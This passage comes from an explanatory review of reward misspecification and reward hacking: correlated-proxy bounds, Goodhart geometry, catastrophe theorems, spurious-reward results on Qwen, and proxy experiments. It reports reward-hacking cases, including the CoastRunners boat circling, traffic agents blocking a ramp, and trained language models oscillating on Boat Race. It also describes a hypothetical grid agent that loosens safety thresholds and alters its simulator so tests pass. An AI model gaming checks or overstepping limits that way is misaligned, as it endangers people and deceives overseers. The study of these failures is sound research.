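| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

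Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the reference policy everywhere. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the occupancy penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. For text, where the two comparisons coincide, the small gain comes from replacing KL with chi-squared.

These figures are for the best strength of each kind of penalty, which the experimenters found by comparing true returns. A designer without access to the true reward would have to rely on an estimate of r to choose the strength. The occupancy penalties also did well over a wider range of strengths than the action penalties, which helps.

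### Training against the worst reward that fits

Many rewards can have the same correlation r with the proxy, so an estimate of r does not identify the true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* treats training as a game against an imagined adversary. For each policy, the adversary picks the reward with correlation r under which that policy performs worst, and the aim is to find the policy that performs best in this worst case.

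The adversary's best choice has an exact formula. Split the true reward into r times the proxy plus an uncorrelated remainder, the reverse of the earlier split. The proxy's gain g accounts for part of the policy's departure from the reference policy, and the adversary can exploit only what is left. The guaranteed true gain is therefore

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

With r = 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the new formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.46, compared with 0.375 from the earlier bound. With a proxy gain of 0.6, both bounds equal zero. For every r and divergence, the two bounds reach zero at the same proxy gain. The new formula therefore doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies, but it gives a more accurate figure for how much a policy might gain or lose.

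A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. This limits the rewards the adversary can choose and lets people see which features count against the policy in the worst case. In five environments, both versions had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, which is not surprising because they train for that quantity. They also had higher average returns and less variation across a wide range of correlations, which is more informative.

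The designer still has to supply the correlation r, which is used as a setting for how cautious the method should be. Suppose the designer assumes 0.8 but the true correlation is 0.5. At a divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.7 looks safe because it exceeds the threshold of 0.6. But the correct threshold is 0.87, so the policy could lose up to 0.27 standard deviations of true reward.

### Why the true return rises and then falls

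These bounds compare a finished policy with the reference policy, but they don't explain why training so often helps at first and then does harm. This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of the pattern.

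Suppose a cleaning robot decides each day whether to vacuum and, separately, whether to wax the floor. Its owner gets 2 points of value from vacuuming and loses 1 from waxing, because wax makes the floor slippery. The proxy measures how good the floor looks and gives 2 points for vacuuming and 1 for waxing. A policy is a pair of probabilities, one for each job, so the set of all policies forms a square. The robot starts in the middle, doing each job half the time.

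The fastest way to raise the proxy return is to increase vacuuming by two units for every unit of waxing. This also raises the true return until the robot reaches the edge of the square, where it vacuums every day. After that, the robot can raise the proxy return only by waxing more.

| Stage | Vacuums | Waxes | Proxy return | True return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50% of days | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
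| Reaches the edge | 100% | 75% | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End of training | 100% | 100% | 3 | 1 |

In larger environments, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each reward defines a direction in this polytope, and Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between the directions of the true reward and the proxy. They first remove any part of a reward that can't affect how it ranks policies, so potential-based shaping doesn't change the angle. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. In the cleaning example, the angle is 53°.

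If the angle between the rewards is below 90° and training starts inside the solid, for example with a random policy, the first stretch of the steepest path always raises the true return. When the path reaches the solid's boundary, it has to turn. Each turn takes it further from the direction of the proxy, so the proxy return rises more slowly per unit of distance, and the new direction may lower the true return. This risk grows as training continues and is smaller when the angle is small.

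Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in grid, cliff-walking, random and tree-shaped environments, varying the size, the discount factor and the rewards. They computed policies by exact planning and increased the optimisation pressure in steps. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice, but the experiments show that the effect can occur without a neural network or a learned reward.

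### When to stop, and what stopping costs

The geometry also gives a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. At each stage, the designer measures how much the proxy return rises per unit of distance travelled through the solid, and stops when this rate falls below sin θ times the rate on an unconstrained path in the proxy's direction. Any further step would lower the return under at least one reward within angle θ of the proxy.

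For the cleaning robot, the proxy return rises by √5 ≈ 2.24 per unit on the first stretch and by 1 along the edge. With θ = 53°, the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79, so training stops at the edge, where the true return is highest on this path. With θ = 20°, the threshold is 0.77, so training continues along the edge. Continuing is correct because every reward within 20° of the proxy gives waxing positive value.

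Stopping early loses some true return when the true reward is not the worst one possible. If the owner in fact valued waxing at half a point, the rule with θ = 53° would still stop at the edge and earn a true return of 2.375, when 2.5 was available. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true return but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

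Finding θ is probably harder than finding r. A correlation is also the cosine of an angle, but that angle weights each step by how often the reference policy takes it, whereas Karwowski and colleagues' angle is unweighted. The misplaced camera has a correlation of 1 with the true reward but still makes a positive angle with it, because the unweighted angle includes the corner under the lens, where the reference policy never goes. Setting an upper limit on θ therefore requires some knowledge of the true reward everywhere the agent could go. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this limit from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expensive evaluations such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too high, the agent stops too soon but stays safe, while if it is too low, the true return may fall as far as it would have without the stopping rule.

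### When proxy data saves expert data

Designers often have a little expert data and a lot of proxy data. A hospital might have thousands of ratings from lay readers and a few dozen from doctors. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) prove that adding proxy feedback reduces the amount of expert data needed to learn the true policy if the feedback meets certain conditions. They also derive a way to structure a language model so that it benefits from this reduction.

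Suppose, for example, that the doctors' scores were an exact straight-line function of the lay ratings. The designer would then need only two of the doctors' scores to find the line, and could use it to convert every lay rating into a doctor's score. But the designer has to know beforehand that the relation is a straight line, since any two points fit a line whatever the real relation is.

The conditions in Zhu and colleagues' theorem are sufficient, so proxy data may also help when the conditions fail. Zhu and colleagues propose using these conditions to decide what data to collect for a given task. Doing so still requires reason to believe that they hold, and sparse expert judgements may not be enough to test them.

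### Unlimited optimisation of a fixed proxy

Staying near the reference policy and stopping early both limit how hard the agent optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers an agent without these limits that knows its environment and fully maximises a proxy fixed in advance. It argues that the result tends to be catastrophic unless the designer has supplied an enormous amount of information about what people want.

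One of its examples is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, with a proxy based on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. An incompetent agent does little damage, because nobody accepts its code. A very capable one reduces the number of outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which makes a large blackout much more likely.

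The argument has two baselines. The first is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences. Such a policy is useless but mostly harmless, such as one that makes a robot fall over and lie still. The second is the result of competently maximising an arbitrary reward, which would rearrange the world in ways unrelated to human preferences. A catastrophe is a result below some safety threshold V that lies between these baselines.

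The theorem puts a lower limit on the information, in bits, that a proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to stay above the threshold on average:

bits ≥ D/p.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. D compares V with a number ε, which is the second baseline plus half a standard deviation:

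D = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε)).

When ε is small, D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Because any single safe outcome may be unattainable, the proxy has to contain something like a list of alternatives, whose length grows with 1/p.

The total depends heavily on the inputs. With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not a prohibitive amount of data. The paper's estimate for a coding agent is much higher, because each outcome is a long record of prompts, data and logs that might take terabytes to specify, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Because D grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, it reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among possible outcomes.

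Good outcomes may well be that rare, since almost every random string of data is noise. A short rule against noise would then exclude nearly all the bad outcomes. The theorem doesn't allow for such a rule. It assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others, whereas real preferences have far more structure.

A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into known clusters, with identical rewards within each cluster and independent rewards between clusters. The paper argues that 1/p can stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But the size of D now depends on how rare safe clusters are, and they need not be rare if all the noise falls into a few clusters.

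Both theorems also assume that which outcomes are attainable is independent of how good they are. Nobody can measure p or ε for the real world, so we can't tell whether an actual set of human judgements contains enough bits.

The same paper proves a more hopeful result about limited agents. Suppose a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the best of the uninformed policies, and some of these policies are better than others. Then for any budget of bits, however small, some proxy within that budget and some penalty strength give a better result than the first baseline. The proof doesn't show how to find that proxy or penalty strength.

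The catastrophe theorems don't cover a designer who keeps correcting the reward while watching the agent. They also don't settle what happens with most current AI systems, which developers train for a limited time and then deploy with frozen parameters. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise a reward after deployment, and the paper leaves open whether it might behave as if it did.

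## Why a wrong reward can train well and the true reward badly

The proofs so far mostly compare policies. They don't show whether a learning algorithm that starts from random behaviour will reach the better one. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which it doesn't. The agents are simulated pedestrians whose true objective is to reach a goal using as little energy as possible. Agents trained on energy use learned to stand still, while agents trained on an altered reward reached their goals efficiently.

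### Walkers that save energy by standing still

In a standard model from biomechanics, a person walking at v metres per second uses

2.23 + 1.26v²

joules per kilogram of body weight every second. The first term is the cost of being alive and the second is the cost of moving. A metre takes 1/v seconds, so the energy per metre is 2.23/v + 1.26v. Slow walkers pay the first cost for longer, and fast walkers pay more of the second. The sum is lowest where the two parts are equal, at v = √(2.23/1.26) = 1.33 metres per second. This is close to the speed at which people actually walk, and it costs 3.35 joules per kilogram per metre.

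Suppose the goal is 10 metres away and the episode ends on arrival or after 20 seconds. The last column of the table uses a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step.

| Behaviour | Energy used | Discounted energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walks to the goal at 1.33 m/s | 34 | 24 |
| Walks to the goal at 0.7 m/s | 41 | 22 |
| Stands still | 45 | 19 |
| Wanders at 0.67 m/s, never arrives | 56 | 24 |
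| Wanders at 1.33 m/s, never arrives | 89 | 39 |

Without discounting, walking to the goal at 1.33 metres per second is the best policy, as it should be. But an untrained agent moves at random and rarely reaches the goal, so almost all its experience falls in the bottom two rows. The first improvement it finds is slowing down, which takes it from 89 to 56 and then to 45. Once it stands still, any small movement uses more energy, so it stays still.

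Discounting also reverses the order of the first three rows, a problem that would remain even if the agent explored perfectly. A walker uses its energy early, when the energy penalty counts almost in full, while most of the penalty for standing still comes later and counts for less. At this distance, no walking speed gives a higher discounted return than standing still. If the goal is only 5 metres away, walking is better than standing still, but the best speed falls to about 1.1 metres per second.

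The time limit matters too. Even without discounting, standing still for 20 seconds uses less energy than the most efficient walk if the distance is more than about 13 metres. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the limit has to be more than twice the walking time to avoid this.

### A reward for approaching the goal

Their remedy is to add a reward for approaching the goal, equal to a coefficient c times the speed in the goal's direction. For an agent walking straight at the goal, the reward per second becomes

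−2.23 − 1.26v² + cv.

Walking at 1.33 metres per second increases the energy penalty by 1.26 × 1.33² = 2.23 per second compared with standing still, and the new term adds 1.33c to the reward. Walking at that speed therefore gives more reward than standing still when c is greater than 2.23/1.33 = 1.68. In general, this threshold is the square root of the product of the two energy constants. A coefficient only just above 1.68 is still too small, because the agent would get more reward per second by walking at half the desired speed.

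Doubling the bound to 3.35 gives

−2.23 + 3.35v − 1.26v² = −1.26(v − 1.33)².

The right-hand side is the negative of a perfect square, so it is zero at 1.33 metres per second and below zero at every other speed. Discounting multiplies each second's reward by a positive number, so it can't raise a total above zero. Walking straight to the goal at 1.33 metres per second is therefore the best policy for every discount factor. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found the same coefficient by differentiating the discounted return with algebra software. With a smaller coefficient, every second of walking earns a negative net reward, and discounting favours delaying it by walking slowly, while a larger coefficient makes the net reward positive, and discounting favours hurrying.

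The added term resembles potential-based shaping, but it lacks the discount factor that Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem requires. It works because of this omission. The best policy under the discounted reward here is to stand still, and the theorem guarantees that shaping with the discount factor would have preserved that policy.

### What the walkers learned

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained agents in five scenes of 20 to 50 walkers. In one, the walkers start around a circle and cross to the opposite side, and in another they have to let a moving obstacle pass. The score is the energy used, including energy for acceleration, plus an estimate of the energy a walker would still need to reach its goal. All the training rewards also included a bonus for arriving and a penalty for collisions. The table gives average scores over eight training runs, and lower scores are better.

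| Training reward | Circle | Crossing | Corridor | Moving obstacle | Narrow opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy only | 460 | 454 | 451 | 463 | 460 |
| Energy and approach | 67 | 81 | 103 | 108 | 106 |
| Energy with acceleration, and approach | 75 | 74 | 96 | 85 | 106 |
| Approach and a penalty for speeding | 59 | 88 | 99 | 120 | 130 |
| Speeding penalty first, energy later | 58 | 66 | 78 | 111 | 95 |

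Agents trained without the approach term stood still in every scene, despite the bonus for arriving. Standing still for 20 seconds uses only about 45 joules per kilogram, so most of their score comes from the estimate for the unfinished journey. The size of the gap therefore depends on how the experimenters chose to count failure, though the agents failed to arrive regardless of that choice.

In the last row, agents first trained on the approach term and a penalty for exceeding their comfortable speed. They then trained on energy, the approach term and a final penalty for not arriving. This two-stage training or a close variant gave the best average in four of the scenes. The exception was the scene with the moving obstacle, where the first stage taught agents to dash in front of the obstacle and the second didn't teach them to wait. Agents trained on energy from the start did learn to wait.

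In the circle scene, the experimenters also took agents that had already learned to reach their goals and removed the approach term from their reward, leaving only energy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agents soon stopped walking, even if they still got a bonus for arriving. Without discounting, they did as well as the agents that kept the approach term. Starting with trained agents removed the difficulty of learning from scratch but not the effect of discounting. The true objective became a workable reward when both problems were removed. Training without discounting from the start is less practical because it is unstable.

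A small change to the approach reward can cause a different failure. An earlier reward from the same research group combined an approach term with a penalty based on the difference between the agent's speed and 1.33 metres per second. Unlike the perfect square, this penalty ignores direction, so an agent that meets a crowd can detour at full speed when slowing down would be more efficient, much like the bicycle that rode in circles. Agents trained on a reward of this type scored 277 at the narrow opening, compared with about 106 for agents trained on energy and approach.

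Energy use is itself a proxy for what Kwiatkowski and colleagues want, which is crowds that look human. They chose energy because they could compute it. The experiment has a true reward only in the sense that they fixed a score in advance.

### When an accurate reward gives almost no slope

The beginner walker's reward gave it a clear direction of improvement, but that direction led to standing still. A reward can also fail by giving the learner hardly any direction. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. When small adjustments in any direction barely change the expected reward, learning is slow, however well the reward ranks outputs.

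Take a model that gives either a good or a weak reply, and let a parameter θ set the probability of the good one through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). If the replies earn g and b, the slope of the expected reward is

p(1 − p)(g − b),

and the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)) · (g − b). The slope can therefore never exceed half the standard deviation.

Suppose the model could also produce gibberish but almost never does. One reward model, a network that scores replies, gives −1 to gibberish, 0.50 to weak replies and 0.51 to good ones. It ranks all three correctly, but with p at about one half the slope is only 0.0025. Another reward model gives −1 to weak replies, 0 to gibberish and 1 to good ones. It wrongly ranks gibberish above weak replies, yet its slope is 0.5, which is 200 times steeper. Both score replies between −1 and 1, but the first uses three quarters of that range to separate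 gibberish from everything else, which hardly helps a learner that almost never produces gibberish. Its scores for weak and good replies differ by only 0.01.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove this for language models in general. If V is the average variance of the reward over the initial model's own replies, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

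constant × V^(−1/3).

The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. An earlier result had shown that low variance makes the slope small at the start of training. Razin and colleagues showed that the higher derivatives are small as well, so the slope cannot quickly get steeper.

They also prove that for any initial model, some perfectly accurate reward trains it arbitrarily slowly, while some almost entirely inaccurate reward trains it fast. The inaccurate reward gives one excellent reply a high score and all other replies low scores, ranking those others in nearly any order. A related theorem shows that the better of two rewards can depend on the initial model, because a reward may give clearly different scores to one model's replies but similar scores to another's. These two results assume a simplified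 model with a separate parameter for every reply, and all the proofs assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model as a simulated true reward. They trained five smaller reward models on its judgements and built a sixth proxy by compressing the true scores while keeping their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale and used each to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model.

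| Reward used for training | Variance over the model's replies | Pairs of its replies ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five learned reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate learned models did. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of these models beat training on the true reward itself. With further training, the true reward levelled off earlier under the learned models and sometimes fell, so their advantage fits the most lenient grade of recovery, "better up to a point".

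After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of rewards, one of which the experimenters built to have low variance, so they illustrate the theorem but are weak evidence of how strong the effect usually is. High variance isn't enough on its own. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

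### Errors that help and errors that hurt

Variance is a single number for the whole reward, so it doesn't show which mistakes matter. Shang and colleagues classify individual errors by following which outputs gain probability during policy-gradient training. In the simplest version of their model, every output has a score that determines its probability, and training changes this score at a rate of

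(probability of the output) × (its reward − the current average reward).

Training raises the policy's score for an output only if the output's reward is above the current average, and raises it faster if the policy already produces that output often. Suppose an excellent output earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and everything else earns −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The excellent output's score rises at a rate of 0.001 × 1.82 ≈ 0.002, and the mediocre one's at 0.1 × 1.62 ≈ 0.16, about 90 times as fast. The mediocre output soon has nearly all the probability, which brings the average reward close to 0.8. Training then stalls because the excellent output is only 0.2 above the average and has become even rarer.

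If the designer wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the excellent output is above average, so the policy moves straight towards it and learns faster because of the error. For the walkers, standing still is the mediocre output, because its penalty is 45, compared with 34 for arriving and more than 45 for most failed attempts.

Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre output can delay training for arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If the best output has initial probability p, training on the true reward takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13), while training with the helpful error takes at most on the order of 1/p. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows slowly as p falls. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 when p is one in a million, although the actual delay may be much longer.

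| Error in the proxy | Typical effect |
| --- | --- |
| Bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: can cause reward hacking |
| Bad but common output gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| Wrong score, but below the initial average | Harmless, unless the output is the best one |
| Wrong score for an output the policy almost never produces | Harmless for a limited time |
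| Mediocre but common output gets a low score | Helpful: the policy avoids stalling on it |

In the proof, an error on a rare output is harmless only if the output's probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a rare exploit may still come to dominate if training runs long enough. A model that can't produce the exploit at all is safer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, notes that a policy too weak to trigger a grader's fault can't benefit from it.

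The theory also assumes that raising one output's probability doesn't directly raise the probability of similar outputs, but in a neural network it often does. If the mediocre and excellent outputs have similar features, learning the mediocre one may lead the policy to the excellent one, and Shang and colleagues show that the stall then need not occur. If their features point in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the excellent output.

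This affects whether to give partial credit. In one experiment, a small language model had to satisfy two constraints in each reply, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point per constraint, and the other gave a point only when the reply met both. When the model already met one constraint far more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally difficult at the start, both rewards tended to work. But in some cases where one constraint was much harder, the model learned both quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward, so knowing how often the model initially meets each constraint isn't enough to choose between the rewards.

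Shang and colleagues also used the classification to choose between reward models. The usual accuracy measure counts every wrongly ordered pair of replies as a mistake. Their measure ignores a mistake if the worse reply still scores below the language model's current average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked how well each measure predicted the gain in true reward. Their measure usually predicted it better, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The classification can explain why an error helped or hurt, but so far it is a poor guide to choosing a reward model.

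### Trading alignment for influence

Success conditioning is a simple training method with an exact formula for when a wrong reward beats the true one. The designer records many episodes, keeps the successful ones and trains the policy to imitate the actions in them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that doing this exactly with the true criterion for success never makes the policy worse. The improvement may be tiny, though.

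His example has two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a policy that picks each half the time. The better action accounts for 50.5% of the successes, so a new policy trained on them chooses it 50.5% of the time. The success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain, because the successes contain almost no information about which action caused them.

Russo measures this with a quantity called action influence. For each state, it takes the chance of success after each action, divides the standard deviation of these chances by their mean, and squares the result. If the designer uses a proxy for success, then in each state

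gain with proxy ÷ gain with true criterion = √(proxy influence ÷ true influence) × alignment,

where the gain is the immediate advantage of the new choice of actions, and alignment is the correlation between the actions' advantages under the proxy and under the true criterion.

Suppose a proxy marks the worse action as successful 10% of the time and the better one 90% of the time. It greatly exaggerates the difference between them, but its alignment is 1. Its influence is (0.4/0.5)² = 0.64, compared with (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001 for the true criterion, and the square root of their ratio is 80. The new policy picks the better action 90% of the time and succeeds 50.4% of the time. This is a gain of 0.4 percentage points, 80 times the 0.005-point gain from training on the true criterion.

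With more than two actions, a proxy can gain influence over the policy while becoming less aligned with the true reward. A common proxy counts an episode as successful if its return exceeds some threshold. Russo considers 100 actions with returns between 0 and 1. One action reliably returns about 0.9. The other 99 are gambles that average 0.5, with returns often close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.7, the reliable action succeeds 99% of the time and a typical gamble 37%, so the proxy strongly favours the right action. With a threshold of 0.99, the reliable action succeeds only 1.5% of the time and a typical gamble about 6%. The policy then learns to gamble, and its true return falls.

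The formula covers a single, exact round of success conditioning. Russo shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, collecting fresh episodes after every small update turns the method into a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The formula doesn't predict the final policy after many such updates.

### Gains from random rewards

A proxy unrelated to the true reward has an alignment of zero, so by this formula training on it should produce no improvement on average. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reported large gains from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, on random rewards. The paper measured these gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Co-author Nathan Lambert gave an earlier set of figures in his Interconnects blog post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. The table shows gains in percentage points.

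| What earned the reward | Blog post | Paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 24.6 | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| Chance | 15.8 | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 19.8 | 13.8 |

The same rewards often had no effect on Llama and OLMo models, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that some of these models got worse. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. The last two rows are in a different order in the two sets of figures, so small differences between the spurious rewards probably mean little.

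Random rewards shouldn't push the model in any consistent direction. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If a coin flip determines each reward, every answer is as likely to be reinforced as discouraged.

Shao and colleagues trace the gains to a safety feature called clipping. It stops GRPO from raising the probability of a token (a word or part of one) once that probability has risen by a set proportion, and from lowering it after a similar fall. A token that has passed its ceiling can therefore only move down, and one that has passed its floor can only move up. If the proportion is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 has a ceiling of 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its ceiling, which would be 1.08, so clipping can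 push it up but never down. Random rewards combined with clipping therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, although it can't run it. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers that did so from 65% to over 90%. If this habit suits the problems, strengthening it raises the score without teaching any mathematics. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports the view that the model already had the ability. Switching from the default prompt to one unrelated to mathematics raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4%, with no training.

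Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the gains from spurious rewards in *Reasoning or Memorization?* but attributed them to memory. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem word for word. This suggests that Qwen had seen many of the MATH-500 problems during its original training, and that spurious rewards made it better at retrieving the answers. Much of the apparent improvement also came from the test format, because even before reinforcement learning the model did far better without the standard chat template than with it.

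For a clean test, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards gave steady gains on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. They conclude that this rules out general mathematical strength as the explanation. That conclusion is a little too strong, because long decimal calculations differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

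*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the Qwen model that appear to switch it from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what is in dispute.

Qwen's memorization alone doesn't explain other results. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping under random rewards makes a model more confident, but that confidence alone doesn't improve its answers. They propose an explanation of how spurious rewards can help even without leaked test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers*, they think clipping is too weak to carry a signal and the strength of the initial model matters more. That paper considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

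*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model, but only on two types of logic puzzle. It also found that training a general Qwen model with correct rewards made it solve such puzzles with less code and more reasoning in ordinary language, while random rewards did not significantly change how often it wrote code. A random reward can therefore produce test scores close to those from the true reward without teaching the model the same way of solving problems.

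## Experiments in which the true reward is known but hidden from the agent

The dispute over Qwen's gains from random rewards is hard to settle because a higher MATH-500 score can come from either reasoning or memory. Experimenters avoid that ambiguity when they train an agent on a proxy and score it with a hidden performance function, because they measure the proxy return and the true return separately.

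To interpret the two numbers, we also need to know the true return before training, so that we can tell whether training did any harm. And we need to know the proxy return that good behaviour would have earned, because otherwise we can't tell an agent that exploits the proxy from one that has learned very little.

### From a boat race to nine proxies

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example, in which an agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, and still scored 20% more than human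 players on average.

The true reward here was an informal idea of good racing, so OpenAI could not measure how far the agent fell short of it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) defined a true reward for each of four simulated tasks and trained agents on nine proxies. Some proxies give the right considerations the wrong weights, some replace one quantity with another, and one covers only part of the road network. The last column of the table shows how the true return changed as the agent's neural network grew.

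| Task and true reward | Proxy | True return with larger networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic: short commutes, little acceleration | Penalizes acceleration too little | No fall |
| | Penalizes lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| | Average speed instead of commute time | Sudden fall |
| | Speed near the junction only | Sudden fall |
| Pandemic: health, economy, political cost | Gives health too little weight | No fall |
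| | Ignores political cost | Sudden fall |
| River Raid (video game): points, smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No fall |
| | Penalizes shooting | No fall |
| Glucose: low expected cost of treatment | Health risk instead of cost | Gradual fall |

In the traffic task, the agent controls a few cars among many simulated human drivers. The proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size blocked the ramp instead, the same exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues later saw. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward also includes a penalty for the political harm of restricting people before they can see a reason for it.

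The glucose task shows how much the results depend on the experimenter's choice of true reward. Pan and colleagues adopt the perspective of a patient with little money, so the true reward is the expected cost of treatment and the proxy is health risk. Larger networks reduced the risk, but the extra insulin they used cost more than the hospital visits it avoided. Laidlaw and colleagues later made health the true reward, and the larger networks might well have counted as an improvement by that standard.

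Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried three other measures of how hard an agent can optimise, each on one task. In River Raid, longer training first raised both the proxy and true returns and then lowered the true return, although larger networks had caused no such fall with the same proxy. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic task and more frequent testing for infection in the pandemic task lowered the true return but left the proxy return about the same, so the fall in those two cases looks more like drift than exploitation of the proxy.

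Pan and colleagues found that agents hacked proxy rewards even when the proxy and true returns were highly correlated. They recorded 30 episodes from an agent very early in training and 30 from the same agent at its highest proxy return, and correlated the proxy and true returns within each set. The correlation was lower in the trained agent but still high in most cases. Only one proxy, average speed in the merging task, had a negative correlation. The proxies with the very highest correlations caused no hacking.

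However, these correlations compare episodes of a single policy. Light traffic raises speeds and shortens commutes whatever the agent does, so both returns can rise and fall together across episodes, but this doesn't show how they would change under a different policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation bound has the same limitation, since it guarantees little for policies far from the reference policy.

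A designer who sees only the proxy return would get no warning of the sudden falls in true reward. Pan and colleagues therefore tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. The best detector varied from task to task, and every detector did about as well as random guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

### Language models in Boat Race

Leike and colleagues adapted CoastRunners into a grid called Boat Race. The agent moves around a ring of eight cells, four of which have arrows. It gets 3 points for entering an arrow cell in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point for every step. The hidden score is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise moves.

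Çağatan and Zhao presented this grid to language models as text, with 50 steps per episode instead of the original 100. They tested four large models without further training. They also trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The first two rows of the table follow from the rules, and the others are measured averages.

| Behaviour or model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
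| --- | --- | --- |
| Clockwise laps throughout | 25 | 50 |
| Back and forth on one arrow | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | −24 | −23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | −35 | −29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 14B after training | about 22 | about 0 |
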